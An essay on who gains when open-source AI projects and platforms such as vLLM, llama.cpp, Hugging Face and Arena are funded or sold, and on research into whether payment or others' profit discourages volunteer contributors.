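Luu, who works for Inferact, thanked 60 people by name for helping with vLLM's testing system. Only two appear as independent contributors. Red Hat employed 15 of the others, more than twice as many as Inferact. Testing needs costly hardware, so company staff probably do a larger share of it than of other work. But one of the two independents, Cyrus Leung, is also in charge of several central components, according to vLLM's *Committers*, the list of about 60 people who can approve changes.

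Contributors can also turn their work into a career, as Lerner and Tirole's theory predicts. *GGML and llama.cpp join Hugging Face* (2026) describes how its author discovered llama.cpp in 2023 as a final-year student in France and later became a core contributor. Hugging Face already employed two core contributors when the rest of the team joined, according to the company's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026). A job like that can be worth far more than a small payment for each patch, but few contributors get one.

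### Why nobody is owed $400,000

An equal split of Inferact's $800 million valuation among vLLM's 2,000 contributors would give each $400,000. That figure doesn't measure what anyone is due, though it makes the founders look as if they had taken a fortune from everyone else.

Contributions are very unequal. Someone who corrected one spelling mistake counts as a contributor, as does someone who spent two years redesigning the engine. People who gained the right to approve vLLM changes had typically submitted at least 30 substantial pull requests and reviewed about ten from others. If the top tenth of contributors had written 72% of vLLM's code, as in the older projects that Lerner and Tirole described, dividing the $800 million by lines of code would give the top 200 people about $2.9 million each and the other 1,800 about $124,000 each. Lines of code would still be a poor measure, because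 ten lines that speed up every answer can matter more than a thousand that support a model nobody uses.

Employers have already paid many contributors for their work. An Nvidia engineer who makes vLLM faster on Nvidia's chips earns a salary for that work, and Nvidia's chips become more useful. A share of Inferact would pay the engineer a second time.

Investors put $150 million into Inferact for part of the company, and the $800 million valuation applies the price they paid to all of it, so there isn't $800 million to divide. The investors own about 19% if the valuation includes their money and about 16% if it doesn't. The cash normally goes to the company to spend on staff and computers, while the founders hold shares that they may not be able to sell for years. Investors in such deals usually have the right to get their money back first, so if Inferact were sold for $150 million, the founders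 might receive nothing for their shares.

The valuation also reflects what investors expect Inferact to earn. They are mainly paying for work that its founders and engineers have yet to do. If those people all left tomorrow, the company would lose most of its value, but vLLM's code would still work.

The earlier contributions still matter. Bornstein and colleagues mention the 2,000 contributors when explaining why their firm invested, and Mo and colleagues call the ecosystem built with those contributors "our foundation". A volunteer who spent her weekends on vLLM can reasonably feel that she helped create the opportunity. But she released her work under a licence that lets others profit from it without paying her, and nobody has a convincing way to work out her share.

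### The dispute over Ollama

Permissive licences usually require credit. The MIT licence, which llama.cpp uses, requires copies of the software to include its copyright notice. This requirement was part of a dispute over Ollama, a popular program for downloading and running models on one's own computer.

Ollama's makers built it on llama.cpp. Gerganov's team had focused on the engine and, as Willison notes, mostly left packaging and user experience to tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. Many people therefore used llama.cpp without knowing its name. Critics complained on GitHub that Ollama's downloadable program lacked the required notice and, more generally, that Ollama gave llama.cpp too little prominence.

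The complaint about the notice concerned a legal duty, which adding a text file is enough to meet. More prominent credit would be a courtesy, but it probably matters more to contributors. If reputation is part of their reward, they need employers and other programmers to know what they did. A manager who uses Ollama every day may never open a licence file or look up who made the engine fast. Gerganov became well known anyway and attracted investors and an employer, but less prominent contributors have more to lose when the credit goes to the program that users see.

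Ollama owed llama.cpp's contributors no money, and naming them on its home page would not have changed that. Hugging Face now plans to make llama.cpp easier for casual users to install and run, which may bring the engine's own developers more recognition.

### What full-time maintainers can do

The best argument for companies such as Inferact is that popular projects create more work than people can do in their spare time. In June 2026, when Hugging Face was already paying his salary, Gerganov complained that reviewing other people's pull requests left him less time than he wanted for coding with a local model (comment quoted by Willison).

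At vLLM, a change to an important component can trigger more than a hundred automatic test jobs. In June 2026 these jobs took 13 million minutes, or about 25 years of running time. Companies donate much of the hardware, which Luu values at millions of dollars a year, but somebody still has to connect it, schedule the jobs and investigate failures.

Ordinary tests also miss some faults. In May 2026 the project released a version that broke one model on certain Nvidia chips and badly slowed another, and it had to issue two emergency patches within days. The team then built a system that runs complete models every night and checks their speed and accuracy. By July it covered 17 combinations of model and hardware. Volunteers seem unlikely to build and run all this in their spare time, because the work is continuous and does little for their reputations unless something goes wrong.

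Support for new hardware and models has also grown quickly. In January 2026, Mo and colleagues said that vLLM supported more than 500 model designs and 200 types of AI chip. By July, Luu put the totals at more than 1,000 model designs and 600 chip types. Inferact can take only part of the credit, since chipmakers and model developers do much of this work and the project was already growing fast before the company launched. Still, the figures are consistent with the founders' promise to expand hardware support.

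### Who decides what stays free

The first argument against the founders is that they have a conflict of interest. Suppose an Inferact engineer finds a way to make vLLM 20% faster. Releasing the improvement would immediately give it to competitors that run vLLM. Inferact could instead keep it private and sell it, but the free version would then be slower than the paid one. The maintainers had less reason to withhold improvements before there was a company.

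Mo and colleagues promised that Inferact's optimisations would "flow back to the community". Bornstein and colleagues wrote that supporting vLLM would be the company's main goal for the foreseeable future, but also that Inferact would build a "next generation commercial inference engine". Inferact can keep both promises if customers pay for convenience and support, but this will be harder if they pay mainly for speed.

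Inferact has released a good deal so far. vLLM's *All Posts* lists 124 articles for 2026. The company or its staff are credited as authors on more than 20, many of which describe faster performance or support for new models in the free engine. The list can't show what Inferact has kept private, if anything.

A company can also steer a project without keeping any code private. llama.cpp's Vulkan component is meant to work on graphics chips from any maker. Nvidia wrote almost none of the changes to it before late 2024 but about half by 2026, according to Lee and colleagues. Nvidia's code was free for everyone, but it benefited owners of Nvidia chips most. In one case, an Nvidia engineer added support for a feature found only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for other companies' chips could follow.

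Contributors have some protection because the licences let people keep using, changing and sharing the versions already released, whatever a company does next. vLLM also belongs to a foundation, which makes it harder for Inferact to treat the project as its own. But the foundation leaves technical decisions to the maintainers. When the project leads can't agree, five lead maintainers decide, and three of them are co-founders of Inferact. A fourth works for Red Hat, which has its own product to sell and could object if Inferact favoured itself. llama.cpp depends more on a single company, because Hugging Face owns ggml.ai and employs Gerganov and his team. However, Lee and colleagues also found an IBM employee in the project's core group.

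The last resort is a fork, and the threat of one gives Inferact a reason to behave well. But a serious fork would need engineers who understand the code, access to hundreds of kinds of chips and the cooperation of companies that release new models. Red Hat or Nvidia could probably manage that. Volunteers could easily copy the code but would struggle to keep up with 64 changes a day. llama.cpp is easier to test on ordinary computers, but a fork would still have to support 17 types of hardware and more than a hundred model families without the people who know the code best.

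## Who is paid when a platform built on users' uploads and votes is funded or sold?

vLLM's contributors can copy the code and carry on elsewhere if Inferact mistreats them. People who upload models to Hugging Face, or who vote at Arena, a website that ranks AI models, have less leverage because they can leave but can't take the other users or the records of everyone's activity with them.

### An audience can't be copied

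People publish models on Hugging Face largely because others look for models there, and others look there because so many people publish on it. Economists call this a network effect, in which each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes a model to read old Norwegian church records, and one user in 100,000 has a use for it. That would be about 180 people among Hugging Face's 18 million users, but only one on a new site with 100,000 users.

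Everyone could therefore prefer the new site and still not move, because whoever moves first finds it almost empty. The volunteer can reduce the problem by uploading her model to both sites, which takes little extra time. But most people will still get the copy on Hugging Face, partly because of Transformers, the company's free software library. When a developer gives Transformers a model's name, it downloads the model from Hugging Face by default.

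Hugging Face's library came before its platform. According to TMTPost's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*, Hugging Face was a consumer chatbot company until 2018, when it gave away the code that became Transformers and let developers run well-known models with a few lines of code. Anyone can fork Transformers and make it download from another site, but it is hard to persuade millions of people to install the fork.

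### What Nvidia is paying for

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang wrote in the announcement that the platform had 18 million users, more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that more than 200,000 companies used it.

Hugging Face's revenue was small relative to its $12.9 billion price. Recurring revenue had passed $100 million a year by July, according to Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing*. Estrada (2026) put annualised revenue at about $150 million in September, so the price was about 86 times annual sales. If a fifth of that revenue were profit and sales never grew, Nvidia would need more than 400 years to earn its money back. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, most of the revenue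 comes from cloud services, such as private versions of the platform and computers that run customers' models.

Nvidia must therefore expect to gain in other ways, most obviously through chip sales. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) includes an investor's estimate that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies, several of which are developing their own chips. A hospital or bank that runs an open model also needs chips, and more customers like these would make Nvidia less dependent on those seven.

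Nvidia would also learn what developers are doing. An analyst at the research firm Forrester, quoted by both Deutscher and Axios, expects Nvidia to see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the technology press does. If engineers at hundreds of companies started downloading models with an unusual design that needs more memory, Nvidia could start planning chips with more memory before its competitors noticed. Only the platform's owner can combine millions of download records, each of which reveals almost nothing alone and would be of no use to the person who made the download.

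### Who gets the $12.93 billion

Hugging Face's stockholders will receive about $11.9 billion, and Nvidia has set aside up to $1 billion in shares to keep employees who join it, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*. Investors valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023. According to press reports cited in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, the company turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025, at a valuation of $7 billion, because the founders wanted to keep the platform independent. Delangue, the chief executive, didn't confirm that offer. If the reports are right, the stockholders will get about 70% more than the $7 billion valuation implied.

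Some of the money will go to Nvidia's competitors. Deutscher notes that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in the 2023 round. That round raised $235 million at a $4.5 billion valuation, which bought about 5% of the company. If that stake has not been diluted since, the round's investors will share roughly $620 million. The three chipmakers will get only part of that, a modest sum for companies of their size. They may care more about whether Hugging Face keeps treating their chips fairly.

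People who uploaded models will get nothing from the sale unless they also own shares. Eric Hartford, who created the popular Dolphin family of open-weight models, told Forlini he would be rich if he got a dollar for every Dolphin download. He called it "unfortunate" that Hugging Face had never given people like him a way to earn money from their models.

Dividing the stockholders' $11.9 billion equally would give each of the 18 million users about $660, or each of the 3 million models about $4,000. As with vLLM, an equal split makes little sense, because 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads in 2025. If half of the money went to the makers of those models, they would get about $2 million per model. The makers of most other models would get little or nothing, because hardly anyone downloads them.

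Even a split by downloads wouldn't settle who should be paid for models like Dolphin, which Hartford made by fine-tuning models that developers such as Meta and Mistral had pre-trained. Those developers bore most of the cost, so they could claim most of his share. He could answer that people chose Dolphin over the original models because of what he added, and nobody has a reliable way to separate the value of his work from the value of theirs.

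### What the uploaders keep

Selling a hosting company doesn't transfer ownership of what its users have uploaded. A volunteer who put her model on Hugging Face under the Apache licence still has her own copy and can publish it anywhere. As with vLLM's code, the licence also lets anyone who has already downloaded the model put it back online if Hugging Face deletes it.

She can copy her model to another site, but the copy starts without the original page's download count, user comments and links from models that people made from hers. If reputation is her main reward, those records are a large part of what she has earned. Other people's programs will also still look for the model at the old address.

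An individual uploader also has almost no bargaining power. Huang describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models. That is less than 0.02% of the models on the platform, so the platform would keep nearly all of its models even if Nvidia removed its own. By contrast, vLLM would struggle if a dozen of its core developers left. Uploaders would have to leave in large numbers before the owner had to listen, and they have no organisation that could coordinate this.

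### Promises of neutrality

In a filing to the US securities regulator, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face will stay open, that people will be able to upload and download the models they choose, and that the platform will still support other companies' chips, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026). Huang also promised on Nvidia's website that nobody will need Nvidia's computing to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it. Delangue told CNBC that he meant to keep running an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia, DW reported. In a July interview with Jaffee and Puccini, he had discussed why he thought the industry needed competition rather than consolidation.

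These promises are worth something, because openly breaking them would embarrass Nvidia. But a filing is addressed to investors and isn't a contract with Hugging Face's users. Huang also resigned as chief executive on 11 November, with immediate effect, so someone else will have to keep the promises he made. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and the promises can't really be tested until then.

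Nvidia could keep all four and still favour its own chips. Suppose the engineers who maintain Transformers make a new type of model run fast on Nvidia chips in the first week and on AMD chips in the sixth. AMD's chips would still be supported, and nobody would have to use Nvidia's. But most developers who tried the model in the first month would do so on Nvidia hardware, and some would design their next model around it. Hartford expects something like this. He told Forlini that Hugging Face had until now leaned towards Nvidia only because so many people used Nvidia's chips, and that ownership would give Hugging Face a reason to disfavour Nvidia's competitors.

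Other developers had similar worries before Nvidia confirmed the deal. TMTPost reported that many on X and the forum Hacker News predicted that search rankings and default settings would come to favour Nvidia, and that some mocked Delangue for selling less than a year after he had spoken of keeping the platform independent. These complaints are poor evidence that people are leaving, because someone who complains may still upload models to Hugging Face.

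Nvidia has a reason to be careful too. An investor told Axios that keeping Hugging Face open to all chips would keep its developers. If Nvidia paid $12.93 billion mainly for the platform's position, it would lose money by driving people away. That is a strong reason to avoid conspicuous favouritism, such as charging AMD users a fee, but a weaker reason to avoid a five-week delay, because hardly anyone would change platforms over one.

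Reuters reported in October that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Regulators can block a merger or attach conditions, so they could make some of Nvidia's promises binding. But competition law protects rivals and customers, and is unlikely to get uploaders a share of the price.

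The Chinese company OSChina concluded that China needs its own independent platform. It has an interest in saying so because it runs Gitee, a code-hosting site with more than 14 million developers. It told TMTPost that communities on American commercial platforms create value that a large company then buys, and cited Microsoft's 2018 purchase of GitHub as the earlier example. OSChina was itself controlled by the search company Baidu until 2023, when it raised 775 million yuan and used it to buy back control, reducing Baidu's stake from about 52% to 14%. In 2025 it made a profit of about 22 million yuan on revenue of 246 million yuan (roughly $35 million).

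OSChina shows that a hosting platform can support itself without funding from a very large company, at least on a smaller scale. But it is now preparing to sell shares to the public. If the sale succeeds, Gitee's users will have a more independent host, and OSChina's shareholders will get the money.

### How votes become a ranking

Contributors to Arena do much less than contributors to Hugging Face. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before the site reveals which models they were. Two Berkeley doctoral students, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena with Ion Stoica, who also co-founded Inferact. The project belonged to LMSys, the group that produced SGLang, and ran on volunteer work, academic funding and sponsorship, according to Zhang's *LMArena*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary.

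The site turns votes into scores with a method much like the one that ranks chess players. The scores are set so that they match how often each model wins:

*chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))*

A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53% of their contests, compared with 50% if their scores were equal. One vote is almost no evidence of a difference that small, because the weaker model still wins 47% of the time. After about 1,200 votes between the two, chance alone would typically move the win rate by about 1.4 percentage points, so a win rate 3 percentage points above 50% starts to suggest a real difference. Votes are valuable only in bulk, which is also why no individual voter could sell hers.

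By April 2025 Arena had collected 3 million votes, and its founders turned it into a company, LMArena, now called Arena. In May 2025 it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million. Andreessen Horowitz, one of its earlier sponsors, co-led the investment with the University of California's investment office. In January 2026 investors valued the company at $1.7 billion.

The $600 million valuation comes to $200 for every vote cast by then. Paid workers could have produced the same number of votes for far less. If a worker earned $15 an hour and took two minutes to read two answers and choose between them, each vote would cost 50 cents, and 3 million would cost $1.5 million. Arena's votes are better because its visitors ask what they actually want to know, while paid workers would have had to invent their questions, but better questions can't explain a 400-fold gap. Investors were mostly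 paying for the visitors Arena expected to attract later, and for its standing as a judge of AI models whose ranking companies quote in their announcements.

### What model developers buy

Visitors use Arena for free, and model developers pay. Zhang describes a business that offers developers private tests, analysis of how their models perform, and software for building Arena's evaluations into their own work. A company with a dozen candidate versions of its next model can have the public compare them under false names, then release the one people like best. By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 of these pre-launch tests.

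Developers can also use the data to improve their models. Arena has published more than 1.5 million of its users' questions and 200,000 votes. Zhang reports that it has committed to releasing up to 20% of its preference data and keeps the rest to support its products. A volunteer who builds a small open model can train it only on the public part.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Cohere, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, argued that this access was very unequal. In Zhang's summary, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open models shared 29.7%, an average of less than 0.4% each. OpenAI and Google each had several models on the site, so comparing either company with a single open model exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still large. Some of the researchers had a stake in the result because Arena ranks Cohere's models.

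The paper's other main complaint was that large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4. Suppose all 27 were equally good and each received 1,200 votes. Luck would typically shift each score by about 10 points in either direction, and the luckiest version would on average score about 20 points too high. A university team that submitted one model would have no such advantage. In practice, some of Meta's versions must have been better than others, and picking the best is ordinary product development. But a reader of the ranking can't tell how much of a high score comes from quality and how much from the number of attempts. The Llama 4 model that did so well on the site was also different from the one Meta released.

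Arena replied that any developer could submit models, and that it was not treating others unfairly when one company chose to test more. That reasonably answers the charge of deliberate favouritism, but a team that can afford to train only one model gains little from being allowed to submit 27.

Voters have their own reason to care, because many of them presumably wanted to help produce an honest public ranking, and Arena now earns its money from the companies it ranks. Zhang considers this a threat to its neutrality. Arena's valuation also depends on trust in that neutrality, so giving in to customers too often would hurt the company and damage what those customers had paid for.

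### Is free service enough payment?

Hugging Face and Arena could both reply that they have always compensated their users with services rather than money. The strength of that reply depends on what the services would cost to buy.

A 7-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte, storing it costs 28 cents a month, which a hobbyist could pay herself. But at 5 cents per gigabyte, each download costs 70 cents, so 100,000 downloads would cost $70,000. Hugging Face spends far less than this because large platforms negotiate much lower prices. A volunteer who rented the service herself might not get a discount, and the bill for a popular model would ruin her. Without a discount, delivery would use up 70 cents of Hartford's dollar per download.

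Hartford would also find it hard to collect the dollar, because under a permissive licence the first buyer could legally put a free copy online. To charge for Dolphin, he would have to release it under a more restrictive licence, which the licences of the underlying models might not allow, and far fewer people would download it. The download numbers are large partly because the model is free, so they overstate how much he could have earned by charging.

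Arena's visitors also get answers in return for their votes. If each of the two answers is 1,000 tokens long and the models cost $15 per million tokens, answering one question costs about 3 cents. Choosing the better answer takes perhaps ten seconds, worth about 4 cents at $15 an hour. The visitor wanted an answer anyway, and many people ask without voting. On these rough figures, neither side gains much at the other's expense in any single exchange.

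It is hard to say that the typical user of either site is exploited, if that means giving much more than she gets. Most uploaders get free hosting for a model that nobody else downloads, and most voters have had free use of some expensive models. The claim of exploitation is stronger for the small group whose models drew people to Hugging Face in its early years. They took a chance on an unproven site and helped make it the one everyone else had to use. An employee who joined at the same time probably received shares for taking a similar risk. BigScience's volunteers, who built BLOOM with Hugging Face's help, also added to the company's reputation.

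The owner can also change the free service that users get in return for their contributions. Hugging Face's founders could turn down Nvidia in 2025 and accept in 2026 without asking uploaders. Arena's earliest voters were helping a university project publish a free ranking, but two years later Arena was a company that kept most of its new data for its own products. An employer has to renegotiate a salary when the job changes, but neither platform had to offer its users anything more when it changed owners or became a business.

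## Do volunteers give less when others profit from their work?

Some people who contribute to vLLM, Hugging Face or Arena might well stop if they learned that the founders had made a fortune. How many would stop depends on what they get from the work and how much of that they lose when someone else profits.

### Two volunteers and a company

For one person, a simpler version of Lerner and Tirole's sum is enough. She contributes if:

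*enjoyment + esteem + career benefit + pay > cost*

Suppose two volunteers each spend four hours, worth $200, improving an inference engine. One is a student looking for her first job, and the other is an engineer about to retire. Then the project's maintainers start a company and raise $100 million. Both volunteers enjoy the work less, because it now feels like free labour for somebody's business. They also get less esteem, since other programmers may assume they work for the company. But the company is hiring, and more employers have heard of the project, so the student's contributions now help her career more.

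| | Student, before | Student, after | Engineer, before | Engineer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | $100 | $80 | $140 | $115 |
| Esteem | $60 | $45 | $70 | $55 |
| Career benefit | $50 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $210 | $225 | $210 | $170 |
| Cost | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |

The student now has more reason to contribute, while the engineer stops. If another student replaces the engineer, the number of contributors stays the same, but the project loses someone with forty years' experience.

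These figures are invented, and with slightly different ones the engineer would stay or the student would leave. Economists call it crowding out when payment, or someone else's profit, reduces the effort people give for free. Nearly all the classic research on it concerns payment to the volunteers themselves.

### When payment backfires

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss started the debate with *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He compared the United States, which relied mostly on paid blood donors, with Britain, where donors were unpaid, and argued that payment drives away people who would have given freely. But the two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of payment.

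Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested the idea with a field experiment in Sweden. They invited people to become blood donors and offered each one either no payment, 50 kronor (about $7), or a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to charity. Payment cut the number of women who agreed by almost half, and the charity option brought it back up. Payment made no significant difference among men.

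Most larger studies have contradicted Titmuss. *Rewarding Altruism*, by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, reports an experiment with nearly 100,000 people in which those offered a reward were more likely to give blood, and larger rewards had a larger effect. Donations dipped for a while after the offer ended, and some donors had only switched to the blood drives that offered rewards, but total donations still rose. Macis later argued that the case against rewards had rested on uncontrolled studies, surveys and artificial laboratory scenarios. But American blood drives often reward donors with gifts, which donors may take as thanks, whereas they may see cash as a wage.

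*Incentivizing blood donation* pooled seven studies with 93,328 participants and found that incentives had no significant effect on whether people donated. It estimated that incentives multiplied the odds of donating by 1.22, with a plausible range from 0.91 (a small fall) to 1.63 (a large rise). Payment probably doesn't reduce the total amount of blood given in most cases, though it puts off some donors.

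The psychologist Edward Deci studied enjoyment instead of generosity. In a 1971 experiment, he had 24 students solve block puzzles in three sessions. In the second session, he paid half of them $1 per puzzle solved. During each session, he told the students they could do as they liked, left the room for eight minutes, and had someone time how long they kept working on the puzzles. In the third session, after the pay had stopped, the students he had paid spent about 50 seconds less of this break on the puzzles than they had in the first session, while the others spent about 28 seconds more.

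Each group had twelve students, so chance could account for much of that difference. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and concluded that when people expect a reward for an interesting task, they spend less of their free time on it afterwards, while praise has the opposite effect. Judy Cameron, David Pierce and other psychologists replied that rewards have this harmful effect only in narrow circumstances.

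The amount of pay may matter too. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave 160 Israeli students a 50-question test. Students who earned nothing extra for right answers got 28 right on average. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel (about 3 cents) per right answer got only 23, while those who earned one or three shekels got about 35. In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected money for charity. Unpaid pairs raised about 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 when the researchers paid them 1% of what they collected and 219 when they got 10%.

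DellaVigna and Pope's *What Motivates Effort?* (2018) tested for the same dip and found none. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. A payment of one cent per thousand presses raised the average from about 1,520 presses to about 1,880. But pressing keys is so dull that there was little enjoyment for pay to reduce, whereas people who fix bugs in their free time presumably enjoy it.

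Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who had worked with Lerner on the economics of open source, proposed in 2006 that payment can also lower the esteem people earn by giving. People give partly to show that they are generous, and payment makes their generosity less convincing. Suppose 50 programmers fix bugs in a project for free, so anyone who sees their names knows they are generous. The project then offers a small payment for each fix, and 150 people who only want the money join in. A stranger who picks a name from the list now has only a one in four chance of finding a generous person. If the reputation was worth $40 to a volunteer, it is now worth about $10.

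A $50 payment would more than make up for the $30 she has lost, but a $20 payment would leave her worse off than before. This could explain why small payments sometimes do more harm than larger ones. It could also explain why the charity option helped in Sweden, since donors could use it to show that they hadn't come for the money. Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested the theory in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009) by asking people to do a tedious task for charity. Paying participants as well made them work harder in private, but not when others could see them.

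The theory fits open source less well. *Career Concerns As Public Good* (Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, 2024) cites earlier research in which pay raised contributors' status, perhaps because a salary shows that a company thinks highly of their work.

None of these experiments had an outsider who got rich. Bénabou and Tirole's reasoning partly applies to that case, because when half of a project's contributors draw a salary, strangers can't tell who the volunteers are. The closest classic evidence on resentment comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Many people reject offers below about a fifth of the total, giving up money to stop someone else from taking what they see as an unfair share. A volunteer who quits out of resentment does something similar, but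 she also hurts everyone else who uses the free software, and the founders' shares didn't come out of money that she could otherwise have had part of.

### Photographers whose pictures trained AI

Unsplash is a website with about 6 million photographs and illustrations that people have given away for anyone to use. In the summer of 2020, it released a set of 25,000 of its images for training AI, including commercial systems. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose work was in the set with those whose work was not. The two groups had behaved alike before the release. Afterwards, the photographers in the set uploaded about 40% fewer new images than the others and were more likely to leave, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, published by Esade, a Spanish business school where one of the researchers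 works.

This is the best evidence that contributors give less when companies use their work for AI. Events that affected every photographer, such as the pandemic, can't explain the gap between the groups. The photographers also hadn't lost interest in taking pictures or moved them elsewhere, because those with Instagram accounts posted there about as often as before.

But the researchers never asked the photographers why they had cut back, and resentment of other people's profits is only one possible reason. Companies could use Unsplash pictures in advertisements without paying long before 2020, so anyone who minded that would probably not have joined. The photographers may also have feared being replaced by image generators, which would be a selfish reason to stop supplying them with pictures no matter who owned them. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and the fall in uploads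 grew after August 2022, when programs such as Stable Diffusion let anyone generate an image from a description.

The photographers in the set were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that forbids the use of its images for AI training. Some may have joined for the money and others to keep their pictures away from AI, and the study can't separate the two motives. Peukert and colleagues also found critical comments about the release in online discussions, so some people were certainly annoyed. Annoyance probably played a part, but the stronger reaction among professionals suggests that self-interest explains a good deal of the response.

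The photographers differ from the student in the table because AI reduced the career benefit in their sum. An improvement to vLLM may get the contributor a job and doesn't compete with her, but a picture in a training set can help a company take the photographer's customers. Illustrators, translators and writers who supply data for open models are in the photographers' position, so what happened at Unsplash is a better guide to their behavior than to that of vLLM's contributors.

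Getty Images, which sells photographs, bought Unsplash in 2021. The sale affected both groups of photographers at once, so comparing them can't show whether it discouraged people from contributing. Hugging Face uploaders therefore can't use this comparison to learn how people react to a takeover.

AI developers lost less than the fall in uploads might suggest. The researchers estimate that over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. Photographers outside the set kept uploading.

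### What sponsorship does to developers

GitHub launched Sponsors in May 2019 to let companies and individuals pay open-source developers directly. Developers create a page listing what they offer sponsors, such as a mention in the documentation, quicker help with problems or an hour of advice. Sponsors don't contract for particular work, so the payments resemble donations more than wages.

*Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) followed about 100,000 GitHub users. After the GitHub Sponsors programme launched, developers who joined it created 54% more new repositories (the folders that hold projects) than comparable users who didn't. But after developers got a first sponsor, they created 16% fewer than joiners who never got one. They also reported fewer problems in other projects, while the number of changes they made to code stayed about the same.

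The 54% is the weaker result. Anyone who joined Sponsors must have been interested in GitHub when they signed up, which could have been as late as 2022. The comparison group only had to be active in early 2018, and some of its members may have given up programming since. The researchers adjusted for how active people were before the launch, but that can't fully correct for people who left later. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from a decline in the comparison group.

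Conti and colleagues think an idea that Bénabou and Tirole published in 2003 best explains the 16% fall. A developer who is offered money may infer that the task is dull, or that the payer doubts she would do it unpaid. A developer who used to think of her project as fun may start to think of it as a job.

They also tested whether the payments were just too small, as Gneezy and Rustichini's results might suggest. GitHub at first matched sponsors' money for one year, up to $5,000 per developer. If low pay put developers off, they should have cut back further when the matching ended and their sponsorship income roughly halved, but they didn't measurably do so.

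A more ordinary explanation is that sponsors take up time. A developer who has promised quick help to twenty sponsors has less time to start something new. Medappa, Tunc and Li's findings in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software* fit this explanation. Sponsored developers reviewed more of other people's pull requests and submitted about as many of their own as before. They asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other for free. A maintainer who reviews more and starts fewer new things may be what users of a popular project need. But Medappa and colleagues did find that new work fell among the developers most involved in the open-source community, where one would expect crowding out.

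Public money may also change what people do more than how many take part. According to *Measuring the Invisible* (2026), grants from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund increased the number of code changes in the projects it supported but not the number of contributors.

Developers disagree about money. Osborne (2024), in *Public-Private Funding Models in Open Source Software Development*, cites some who complain that "money ruins everything" and others who can't keep up with the unpaid work. In *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), most sponsored developers said that sponsorship motivated them but that the amounts were too small. Those who stayed out of the sponsorship programme mainly said that they didn't need the money or didn't contribute for money.

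Most people receive only small amounts from GitHub sponsorships. Hiltz and Ghaleb (2026), in *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships*, counted 7,343 accounts with sponsors in March 2026, and 40,549 that sponsored someone. The programme has paid out more than $100 million since it began, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. Split evenly among those 7,343 accounts, $100 million would be about $13,600 each, or roughly $2,000 a year.

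Sponsors is a poor test of how volunteers respond when a founder makes a fortune, because the sums are modest and both studies follow the developers who received the money. To learn about resentment, researchers would have to follow the unpaid volunteers working alongside a sponsored developer and see whether they do less once she earns money from the project.

### Code that trains coding assistants

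AI companies have trained models on public code and sell them as coding assistants, which puts programmers in a similar position to Unsplash's photographers. Lefrere, Poinsignon and colleagues (2026) studied the activity of about 47,000 GitHub developers before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 in *Generative AI and the division of labor in Knowledge Work*. They suggest that independent developers may become less willing to contribute if they feel that companies are profiting from their unpaid work.

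Both independent and paid developers maintained fewer public repositories after ChatGPT appeared, but the paid developers cut back about 6% more. The gap grew to about 10% after twenty months. If resentment of unpaid use had been the main cause, the independent developers should have cut back more, since nobody had paid them.

That counts against resentment as the main cause but doesn't rule it out. ChatGPT reached everyone at once, leaving no group of developers whose code was safe from AI companies, so the researchers could only measure the gap between the two groups. Independent developers may have resented AI while paid developers had even stronger reasons to withdraw. Lefrere and colleagues suggest that companies used to keep many small public projects partly as advertising and no longer found it worthwhile. People may also have needed small projects less because they could ask ChatGPT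 for the code.

The division into groups is also rough. The preliminary paper counts developers as paid if they name an employer on their profile or have ever contributed to an organisation's repository. A volunteer who once fixed a bug in vLLM would count as paid, since an organisation account owns vLLM's repository.

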